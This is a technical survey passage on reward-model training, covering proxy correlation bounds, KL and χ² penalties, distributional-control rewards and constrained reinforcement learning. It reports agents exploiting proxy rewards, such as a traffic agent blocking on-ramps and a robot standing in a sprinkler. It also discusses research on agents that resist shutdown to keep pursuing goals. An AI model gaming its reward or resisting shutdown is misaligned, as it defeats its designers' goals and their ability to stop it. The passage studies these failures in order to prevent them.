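Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about the true reward itself. They assume that the proxy, the reward used in training, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. An agent trained only on speed blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move. The correlation breaks down because human drivers almost never block the ramps.

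The theorem uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ x(s, a) · (x(s, a)/x_ref(s, a) − 1)

If both gains over the reference are in units of the standard deviation under the reference, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The theorem holds because the proxy is a multiple of the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it, and the divergence limits how much the policy can gain from the remainder. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the root is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. Using the theorem requires an estimate of ρ, and therefore some information about the true reward.

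Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, while KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio. Chi-squared divergence therefore penalises a policy far more heavily for favouring actions that are rare under the reference policy. The policy that exploited the heavy tail above has a KL divergence below 0.03 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A chi-squared limit of 0.03 would have capped its gain at 0.15.

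The other change is to compare occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. Suppose the warehouse robot starts in the corridor and never leaves the loading bay after entering it. Raising its chance of entering from 0.1% to 1% per step gives a KL divergence of only 0.014 in the corridor, but with γ = 0.99, the share of its discounted time spent in the bay rises from 9% to 50%. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of diabetes treatment whose proxy reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail, in general, to guarantee a gain in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of distance are the same.

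The occupancy ratio can't be computed directly in a large environment, so a second network learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. Its output serves as an estimate of the log ratio. An amount proportional to the estimated ratio is then subtracted from the reward at each step.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. In the tomato grid, a robot should water plants, but it also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

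| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy of states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
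| Occupancy of states and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Occupancy of states only, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| None, trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst failures. On glucose, only the occupancy penalties clearly improved on the reference. They captured most of the available gain there, but little of it on the pandemic task. Their advantage also depends on what the occupancy measure includes, since the states-only version did much worse than the action penalties on traffic. For the chatbot, the gap between χ² and KL was within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight for each method by its true reward, which a designer cannot normally measure, so the table shows each method at its best. However, the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

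### Staying within the reference's support

A support constraint forbids actions that the reference would almost never take and lets the policy choose freely among the rest. Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, which Juntao Dai and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to reward models, whose scores are least reliable for text unlike their training data. Its reference is the distribution of next tokens in that data, not the model from before reinforcement learning. During training, the method gives a low value to any token outside the support and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy keeps improving until it reaches the best one within the support, and in their experiments the policy exploited reward-model errors less.

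This constraint suits a reward that is accurate on familiar text but unreliable elsewhere, because it lets the policy settle on the best familiar response. It protects much less well than a quantilizer against harm that the reward doesn't measure. If the support includes every token with a reference probability of at least 1%, the policy can make a token up to 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and a sequence of ten tokens up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. A response can also be very unusual as a whole even if each token is common given the ones before it.

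### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, and some popular ways of doing this do not enforce the intended penalty. With y drawn from the trained policy, the two usual estimators are

k1 = log(π(y)/ref(y))

k3 = ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/ref(y))

Both estimators equal the reverse KL on average, and k3 is usually less noisy. A programmer can subtract either from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating the estimate generally gives the wrong gradient. The policy affects the divergence both through the formula and through which responses get sampled, and differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

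For k1, the remaining gradient is the average of ∇ log π(y), which is zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. For k3, the remaining gradient is that of the forward KL. Many programs use k3 this way to implement group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method that scores each response against others in the same rollout group. These programs therefore apply a forward KL penalty to each token, whatever formula their documentation gives. Tang and Munos find that, over a whole response, this token-level gradient does not correspond to any standard divergence.

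*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using all four combinations.

| Estimator | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
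| k3 | Loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

Putting k1 in the reward gave better results than the other stable combination. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, it improved accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. When training used responses from older versions of the policy, all four combinations were biased, but the same two remained stable.

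*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further complication with GRPO. An early token affects how far the rest of the response departs from the reference, but a penalty in the loss accounts only for each token's own departure. Moving the penalty into the reward does not solve this, because GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which distorts the balance between reward and penalty. Yao and colleagues instead compute the usual GRPO score first, then subtract from each token's score β times the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. In their main test with a large model, this raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct and kept the model closer to the reference.

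### Does forward KL preserve diversity?

Training on checkable answers often makes a model's first attempt more accurate but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL. In their experiments, models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their alternative, DPH-RL, samples the reference policy's answers to each problem before training. On problems that the reference policy nearly always solves, it penalises forward KL using the stored correct answers, and it applies no penalty on the rest. DPH-RL was more accurate than GRPO on mathematics and database queries, for both single and repeated attempts. Some of the gain may come from restricting the penalty to correct answers on reliably solved problems, rather than from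 switching to forward KL.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also favour forward KL, but to match a target based on reward. Their method pulls the relative probabilities of the responses in each rollout group towards proportions given by the exponential of the reward. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, its solutions reached 43.9% of the quality of a near-optimal baseline, against 40.1% for GRPO. The method can balance only the solutions that appear in the group, and it uses squared differences in place of forward KL.

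Other evidence is less favourable to forward KL penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues find that they can also produce a concentrated target, and the stable reverse penalty of Shah and colleagues beat the token-level forward one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes cases where minimising forward KL makes a model forget more than minimising reverse KL does.

Part of the disagreement arises because sources put different distributions first in the forward KL, which trains the model to cover whichever comes first. In DPH-RL, the first distribution is the reference's correct answers, so the model retains its old solutions. In the textbook's example, it is a set of new training examples, and covering them takes probability away from old behaviour. Experiments that use GRPO's standard penalty to represent reverse KL add to the confusion, because its gradient is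 that of a token-level forward KL. The direction of the KL therefore does not by itself determine whether a model stays diverse.

An ordinary KL penalty discourages shifting probability from wrong answers to right ones, even though that shift is the purpose of training. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead use a conditional KL that compares only the two models' correct answers, KL(π⁺ ‖ ref⁺), where the plus sign means "given that the answer is correct". They estimate it by taking the log ratio k1 for each correct response in a group and subtracting the average of these ratios. If three correct responses have log ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, the values are −0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, so the policy is penalised only for the third response, whose log ratio is above average. Doubling the probability of every correct answer adds no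 penalty, because it raises all the log ratios equally.

With a small model trained on mathematics, conditional KL preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and allowed higher accuracy. Training without any penalty gave the best accuracy on problems like those in the training set but did badly on much harder ones. On the harder problems, conditional KL did better than ordinary KL of similar strength. The method has no effect unless a group contains at least two correct responses. It also places no limit on wrong answers, so it would not stop them from becoming more harmful than the reference's.

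### What the policy inherits

Staying close to a reference preserves its faults along with its strengths. If the reference makes the nurse a woman in 95% of its stories and the reward is the same either way, the target keeps that proportion at every β. The filtered model also keeps it, and conditional KL penalizes any change to it. The quantilizer bound is relative to the reference too, so if the reference causes an accident in 1% of episodes, q = 10% allows accidents in up to 10%. A good response that the reference never gives has zero probability in the target, however high its reward. Getting an even split in the nurse stories requires a separate moment constraint, which sets the average of a feature directly.

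## Training for set proportions among outputs

To write a moment constraint for the nurse stories, let φ(y) be 1 if the nurse in story y is a man and 0 otherwise. The constraint E[φ] = 0.5 then requires the nurse to be a man in half the stories, and E[φ] = 1 would require it in all of them.

Many distributions satisfy such a constraint, including one that produces only two different stories. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) choose from these the distribution p closest to the reference policy, meaning the one with the smallest KL(p ‖ ref). They call their method Generation with Distributional Control.

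### The least-changed model

Suppose the reference's outputs have a feature with probability A, and the target is μ. The divergence of any p that meets the target is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the shares:

μ · log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − A))

The other part measures how much p changes the relative probabilities among outputs that have the feature, and among outputs that lack it. It is zero if p leaves them unchanged, and positive otherwise. The least-changed model therefore multiplies the probability of every output with the feature by μ/A, and that of every other output by (1 − μ)/(1 − A).

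Suppose 10% of a reference model's outputs have some feature, and the target is 50%. The distribution that meets this target with the least KL divergence from the reference makes outputs with the feature five times as likely and the others 5/9 as likely. The odds of the feature rise by a factor of 9, and the divergence is about 0.51 nats. A model could also reach 50% by writing one particular text with the feature half the time and no others that have it. If the reference writes that text once in a thousand times, the divergence would be at least 2.8 nats.

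With several features, the solution generally has the form

p(y) = ref(y) · exp(Σ λᵢ · φᵢ(y)) / Z

where each feature has its own weight λᵢ. In the example, λ is log 9, or about 2.2. This is also the form of the best policy under a KL penalty, so a developer who knew the weight could use λ · φ(y) as the reward and train in the ordinary way with β = 1.

The right weight depends on the starting share. Going from 5% to 50% takes a weight of log 19, or about 2.9. An even split on every prompt therefore requires a separate weight for each one. If half the prompts start at 10% and the other half at 90%, a single weight set from the overall share would be zero, because that share is already 50%.

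### Finding the weights and fitting the model

Khalifa and colleagues find the λᵢ by sampling texts from the reference and giving each text y a weight of exp(Σ λᵢ · φᵢ(y)). Gradient descent adjusts the λᵢ until the weighted averages of the features match their targets. If 100 texts out of 1,000 have a feature and the target is half, λ = log 9 gives those 100 a total weight of 900, equal to the total for the other 900. A single yes-or-no feature doesn't need this search, because the formula above gives λ directly. With several features, the search has to find all the λᵢ together, because the features may overlap, and changing one λᵢ then shifts the shares of other features. If no sampled text has a feature, no choice of λᵢ can raise its share.

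The resulting formula scores any text but gives no direct way to generate texts with those probabilities, so the program trains a second model to imitate p. It samples a text y from a proposal distribution and raises the model's log probability of y in proportion to p(y)/proposal(y). On average, this reduces the forward KL from p to the model. The proposal starts as the reference, which seldom produces rare features, so the program replaces the proposal with the model in training whenever that model is closer to p.

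The original experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The first row below comes from a model trained with one constraint, and the other rows from a model trained with four at once.

| Subject of the biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 32% |
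| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The model moved toward the targets every time but fell well short when the target was a large increase. The shortfall comes from the imitation step, because the weights are chosen so that p itself meets the targets almost exactly.

Khalifa and colleagues could compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning only on requirements that every output should meet, such as being very positive in tone. A standard method with a KL penalty met these requirements slightly more often, but with far less variety. In one test, two sentences made up about 80% of the standard method's 10,000 outputs.

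### Group scores that cancel out

Newer methods do without a separate target model and measure the proportions in the rollout group. Most of them build on GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the program samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and gives each a reward. It then computes each response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

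The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two responses out of eight are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Comparing responses with each other removes the need for a second network to predict the expected reward.

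A proportion is a property of the whole group of responses, but scoring the group by its distance from the target and giving every response that same score teaches the model nothing. Each response's score then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested a way around this. They divided 256 responses to a prompt into four subgroups of 64 and compared the subgroups' scores. On most of their training targets, the median error was the same after training as before. All the responses in a subgroup still shared one score, whether each one had moved the proportions towards the target or away from it.

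Scoring whole groups can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose heads should come up 5% of the time, and each group of eight is scored by the gap between its share of heads and 5%, where a smaller gap is better. A policy that never produces heads always has a gap of 0.05. A policy that produces heads exactly 5% of the time has a larger average gap, 0.066, because even one head in eight is 12.5%.

Some group properties, such as the chemical variety of a set of molecules, can't be expressed as counts. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) divides a group's diversity score among its members by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the score changes. It compares several groups generated from the same prompt. When one group is more diverse than the others, the members that contributed most to its diversity receive most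 of the credit.

### Rewards from frequencies

For outputs that fall into categories, calculus gives each output its own reward. Let P(z) be the probability that the policy's output is in category z, and let D be the distance between P and the target P\*. A small change to the policy's parameters changes D at the rate Σ (∂D/∂P(z)) · ∇P(z). The policy-gradient identity gives ∇P(z) as the average of ∇ log π(y) over all outputs, counting those outside category z as zero. Reducing D is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step with the reward

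R(z) = −∂D/∂P(z)

For the squared distance D = ½ · Σ (P(z) − P\*(z))², the reward for category z is P\*(z) − P(z), which is positive if the category is too rare and negative if it is too common. The program estimates P(z) by the category's share of the rollout group, so the reward changes as the policy does. The earlier result that no fixed pair of rewards can make a mixture the only best policy therefore does not apply.

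Suppose that six of eight nurse stories are about women and two are about men, and the target is 50/50. Each story about a woman gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and each story about a man gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Subtracting the mean of −0.125 leaves −0.125 and 0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.217 gives advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, so training makes stories about men more likely.

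These are the same advantages as in the example with two correct answers out of eight, which shows a weakness of dividing by the standard deviation. With only two categories and no other reward, the advantages depend on the counts in the group and on which category is too rare, but not on how far the shares are from the target. A group with two men would produce the same update if the target for men were 26% instead of 50%.

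If all eight stories are about women, each gets a reward of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The mean is also −0.5, so every advantage is zero even though the group is as far from the target as possible. When the model writes about a woman 95% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight contain only stories about women, and at 99%, more than nine tenths do.

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used this kind of reward to make every valid answer equally likely. Their method, GAPO, gives invalid answers a fixed penalty. They had found that leading models of the time chose very unevenly from a list. When asked to pick a country, ChatGPT-4o picked Japan 75% of the time. After GAPO training on random lists of 4 to 12 items, two Qwen2.5 models chose almost evenly from lists on new topics.

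The training also made answers more varied when the question didn't include a list. When asked 500 times for an item in a category such as cities, the larger model gave 147 different answers on average, compared with 24 before training. The effect on other abilities was mixed. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 87% to 91% under lenient marking but fell from 84% to 77% when the answer also had to be in the expected format.

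### Four distances

GAPO covers only even splits. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, allows any target proportions and derives rewards for three more distances. Forward KL here is KL(P\* ‖ P), with the target first. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric. The table gives the rewards for the group with six women and two men, and for a category that should make up 20% of outputs but appears once in a group of 16.

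| Distance | Reward | Woman, 6 of 8 | Man, 2 of 8 | Rare category, 1 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | P\* − P | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Forward KL | P\*/P − 1 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Reverse KL | log(P\*/P) | −0.41 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ · log((P\* + P)/(2P)) | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Forward KL responds most strongly when a category becomes rare, and the squared-distance reward cannot exceed the target share. Reverse KL would give an infinite penalty for a category with a target of zero, so Kulkarni and colleagues replace the zero with a small positive number. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would make all four rows identical if there were two categories and no other reward. The choice of distance matters when there are more categories or a second reward.

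The second reward in their main experiments was for correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target gave each language 20%. The other, "peaked" target gave 0% to the model's usual languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and a third to each of the remaining three. The test prompts did not mention a language.

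By default, the model wrote nearly all its mathematics in English and nearly all its programs in Python. A group containing only English solutions gives no signal about language choice, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions in all five languages. They then trained it on a weighted sum of the correctness reward and the distance reward, with 55% to 90% of the weight on correctness.

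Training on correctness alone undid the even spread. The model moved towards Chinese on GSM8K (the easier mathematics set), towards Spanish on MATH (the harder one), and back to Python on CodeContests (the programming set). Every run trained with the even target ended closer to an even split than any run trained on correctness alone.

The table shows typical accuracy with and without a target, and the remaining Jensen–Shannon divergence from the peaked target. For scale, the divergence from a 50/50 target is 0.005 for a 60/40 split and 0.10 for a 90/10 split.

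| Problems | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy with a target | Divergence, squared reward | Divergence, reverse KL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.0218 | 0.0064 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.0291 | 0.0065 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.0949 | 0.0059 |

All four rewards matched the even target closely on mathematics. Reverse KL came closest to the peaked target on all three sets, and the squared reward was furthest from it. On a simpler task with no correctness reward, such as naming one of five oceans, forward KL fitted best. Hiding the list of valid answers on this task more than doubled the divergence and left at least a tenth of answers invalid.

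The fit on mathematics and programming is also limited evidence. The test pooled four answers to each of 200 problems, so it doesn't show whether the model varied its language across answers to the same problem, as the training reward encourages it to do.

### What the proportions cost in accuracy

MaD-RL was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than training on correctness alone. Part of this loss comes from the target itself. After the initial fine-tuning, the model solved 46.5% of the programming problems it attempted in C++ but only 15.1% of those it attempted in Go, so moving answers from C++ to Go lowers the average even if the model gets no worse at either. Accuracy in some of the weak languages improved with training, rising to between 16.5% and 21.0% in Go. These per-language figures are hard to interpret because the model also chooses which language to use for each problem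 and may use a weak language only for easy problems.

The fixed weights also create a conflict between accuracy and matching the target. Suppose a model solves 45% of problems in Python and 15% in Go, the target is an even split, and correctness has a weight of 0.8. Python earns 0.24 more than Go for correctness, and the shares settle where the distance reward cancels this advantage. If we ignore the other parts of GRPO, Python ends up with 73% of answers under forward KL, 77% under reverse KL and 97% under Jensen–Shannon. Under the squared distance it gets 100%, because the largest possible correction is too small to cancel the advantage.

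The programming results with the even target follow the same broad pattern. With 90% of the weight on correctness, the divergence was 0.007 for forward KL, 0.040 for reverse KL, 0.062 for the squared distance and 0.085 for Jensen–Shannon. When the weight on correctness was 55%, all four divergences were at most 0.03. MaD-RL keeps the weight on the distance fixed, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would raise it until the shares met the target.

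In some runs, a language included in the target fell below 2% of answers. At 2%, the language is missing from 72% of groups of 16 answers, and those groups provide no reward for using it. Once every answer in a group is in the same language, the distance reward has no effect. Kulkarni and colleagues consider recovering lost categories an important unsolved problem.

Rewarding variety does not have to lower quality when no proportions are set. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined a quality reward with a reward for responses that differ in meaning, as judged by a learned classifier. Quality improved along with diversity, which they attribute to the model trying more kinds of response during training. A model trained this way can vary its responses where doing so barely lowers quality, whereas MaD-RL's peaked target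 requires a third of programs to be in Go.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

A language model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Arabi and colleagues asked the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They trained the model with a frequency reward called the witness advantage, which corrects a bias in how GAPO estimates frequencies.

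The bias arises because each output counts towards the share of its own category. In a group of eight, the measured share is therefore 1/8 + (7/8) · P(z) on average. The 1/8 is the same for every category, so centring removes it. The factor of 7/8, however, makes the difference between common and rare categories look smaller than it is, which leaves the trained policy slightly too concentrated. The witness advantage leaves the output itself out of the count:

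reward = 2 · (target share − share among the other outputs)

In the group with six stories about women and two about men, five of the other seven stories are about women when the story being scored is about a woman, so its reward is 2 · (0.5 − 5/7) ≈ −0.43. When the story is about a man, one of the other seven is about a man, so its reward is 2 · (0.5 − 1/7) ≈ 0.71.

Arabi and colleagues prove that, before centring, the average update follows the exact gradient of the squared distance. GRPO's centring reintroduces a small push towards concentration. With groups of 64, this push shifts the final distribution by at most 1.6 percentage points in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

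They don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the error still affects the update. In a test, using only the sign of the reward worked about as well on most distributions, but on those with many rare outcomes the median distance from the target ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. With only the sign, an outcome with a target of 0.1% keeps being rewarded on average until it reaches about 1.1%.

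Training lowered the coin's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still eight times the target. Very rare outcomes remain difficult for this method, since even a perfect sampler would produce no heads in 73% of groups of 64, and those groups give no signal after centring.

The main test used 100 targets from five families of distributions not used in training. The error in the table is the median total variation distance, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

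| Method | Error on unseen families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best sampling temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage cut the error by 36% without damaging other abilities, but the remaining error of 0.376 is still large. On distributions closer to its training, namely new settings of familiar families, it cut the error from 0.483 to 0.161, excluding one family with many rare outcomes. Supervised training reached a lower error of 0.094 on the same distributions, but it made the model much worse at following instructions.

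The comparison on unseen families needs qualifying because those prompts listed the valid outcomes, while the training prompts did not. When Arabi and colleagues trained a model on prompts with such lists, it removed only 24% of the error.

Results were better on tasks with at most six possible answers. Training on survey answers and draws from an urn reduced the model's error by 80% to 92% on new prompts of the same kinds, and by 61% to 72% on a task about book preferences that it had not seen in training. The training also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

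### Distributional Alignment Games

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) derives many of these rewards from a game between the policy and a second player, which chooses a target distribution q over final answers. The policy's reward for an answer z is log q(z), alongside the usual KL penalty. For a fixed q, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability of each response by q of its final answer. The developer's goal determines how the second player chooses q. If the goal is to maximise entropy, for example, each answer z gets a reward of −log P(z), which is larger for rarer answers.

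For a limit on the average of some cost c(z), q is the distribution closest to the policy's current answers that meets the limit. It has the same exponential form as the solution of Khalifa and colleagues, so the reward becomes −λ · c(z), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The game therefore reduces to the usual method for a CMDP, with a KL penalty added. Mohri and colleagues did not test this version. Their experiments with language models trained for consistency rather than variety, by rewarding answers that agreed across different wordings of a question.

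Many of these rewards use the logarithm of an estimated share, which is biased in small groups. On average, it is lower than the logarithm of the true share P by roughly (1 − P)/(2GP), where G is the group size. The error is largest for rare answers. With 16 outputs, it is 0.03 for a share of 50% and 0.28 for a share of 10%. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, prove that rewards which are polynomials in the shares can avoid this bias. For logarithmic rewards, a table of corrected values reduces it to the order of 1/G². The squared-distance reward is a polynomial, yet it usually gave the worst fit in MaD-RL, so bias was probably not the main problem there.

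### Choosing at random between short and long runs

The same idea can apply to an agent's choices between courses of action. An agent that pursues a goal may resist being shut down, because it can usually achieve more by running longer. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Elliott Thornley and colleagues propose training agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths but prefer better results among runs of the same length. Such an agent should choose between run lengths at random.

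Their agents collect coins in small simulated grids and can press a button to delay the end of the run. As in the two-action problem, a fixed reward would not be enough, so the program groups runs into a series and lowers the reward for a run each time the agent has already chosen the same length in that series. It also divides the coins collected by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so longer runs are not worth more.

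In a simplified version, there are two lengths, each repetition of a length multiplies the reward for it by 0.9, and the agent always collects every coin it can. Over ten runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 6.5, while one that chooses at random with equal probability earns 8.0 on average. Alternating strictly would earn an agent 8.2, so it must not be able to see its earlier choices, or it would learn a predictable pattern instead of a random one.

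The trained agents collected most of the available coins and chose the lengths about equally often. Carissa Cullen and colleagues later applied the method to agents controlled by neural networks. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), these agents scored close to the maximum for both coins collected and randomness.

An agent that presses the delay button at random half the time still delays its shutdown half the time, so random choice alone does not make an agent accept shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley argues that an agent without preferences between lengths will, under some further conditions, ignore how likely each length is when it compares its options. It would then have no reason to give up coins to run for longer. How often an agent chooses each length in a grid is only indirect evidence that it lacks these preferences, because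 it can learn to mix its choices there and still have such preferences elsewhere.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also points out that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of the run. If an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run and 10 in a long one, and chooses between them with equal probability, it gets a perfect score but averages only 6 coins.

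## Holding a constraint during training

With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed weight for a constraint. But the multiplier takes many updates to reach the right value, and the policy may break the constraint in the meantime. Sometimes the multiplier never converges.

### Delay, overshoot and oscillation

Suppose the warehouse robot may cross the loading bay three times a day on average. With a penalty of λ per crossing, a crossing earns 1 − λ more than a trip through the corridor, so the right value of λ is 1. Each update changes the average number of crossings by 2 · (1 − λ), keeping it between 0 and 10, and then changes λ by 0.1 times the excess over 3. Training starts at three crossings with λ = 0.

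| Update | Crossings, usual method | λ, usual method | Crossings, damped | λ, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.56 | 5.4 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.01 | 5.1 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.81 | 4.0 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 2.00 | 3.3 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 1.49 | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.89 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 6.0 | 1.12 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

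With the usual method, λ reaches its correct value at the third update, but by then the robot crosses 7.5 times a day. So λ keeps rising until the crossings fall to 3 a day, by which time λ is twice its correct value. The robot then stops crossing altogether, λ falls too far, and the cycle starts again. The crossings keep swinging between about 0 and 6 a day with further updates.

A neural network adds its own delay because it has to relearn its behaviour whenever the multiplier changes. In a small example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), it took about 382,000 rounds of training for the multiplier to pass the point at which the policy should change, but the policy didn't change until about round 390,000.

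### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller, like the cruise control of a car. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind. Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

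λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · D)

Here Δ is the current average cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The usual method has K_P = K_D = 0.

The damped columns of the table use K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 0.3. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as the cost falls. It cannot replace the integral term, because with K_P alone, λ would equal 1 only at an excess of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, so the robot would settle at 6.3 crossings. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit.

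Stooke and colleagues found that the usual method oscillated or overshot in most Safety Gym environments. For a simulated four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations at limits between 50 and 200 and kept the return high. A much larger integral gain, K_I, also removed them, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the return fell.

PID control does not always help, and lowering the average cost does not necessarily shorten the tail. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the 99% quantile was 83 with it and 64 without.

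### The right multiplier can leave the policy undetermined

For any multiplier, the highest penalised return is at least as high as the best return within the limit. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimises this upper bound. For the robot, the bound is 20 − 7λ when λ is below 1 and 10 + 3λ when it is above. The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 13, the best return with three crossings.

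Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. The proof uses a policy's visit frequencies, called its occupancy measure. For example, averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for limits of 2 and 4 gives a policy with a cost of at most 3 and the average of their returns. The same argument works for any two limits and any weighting, so the best return is a concave function of the limit.

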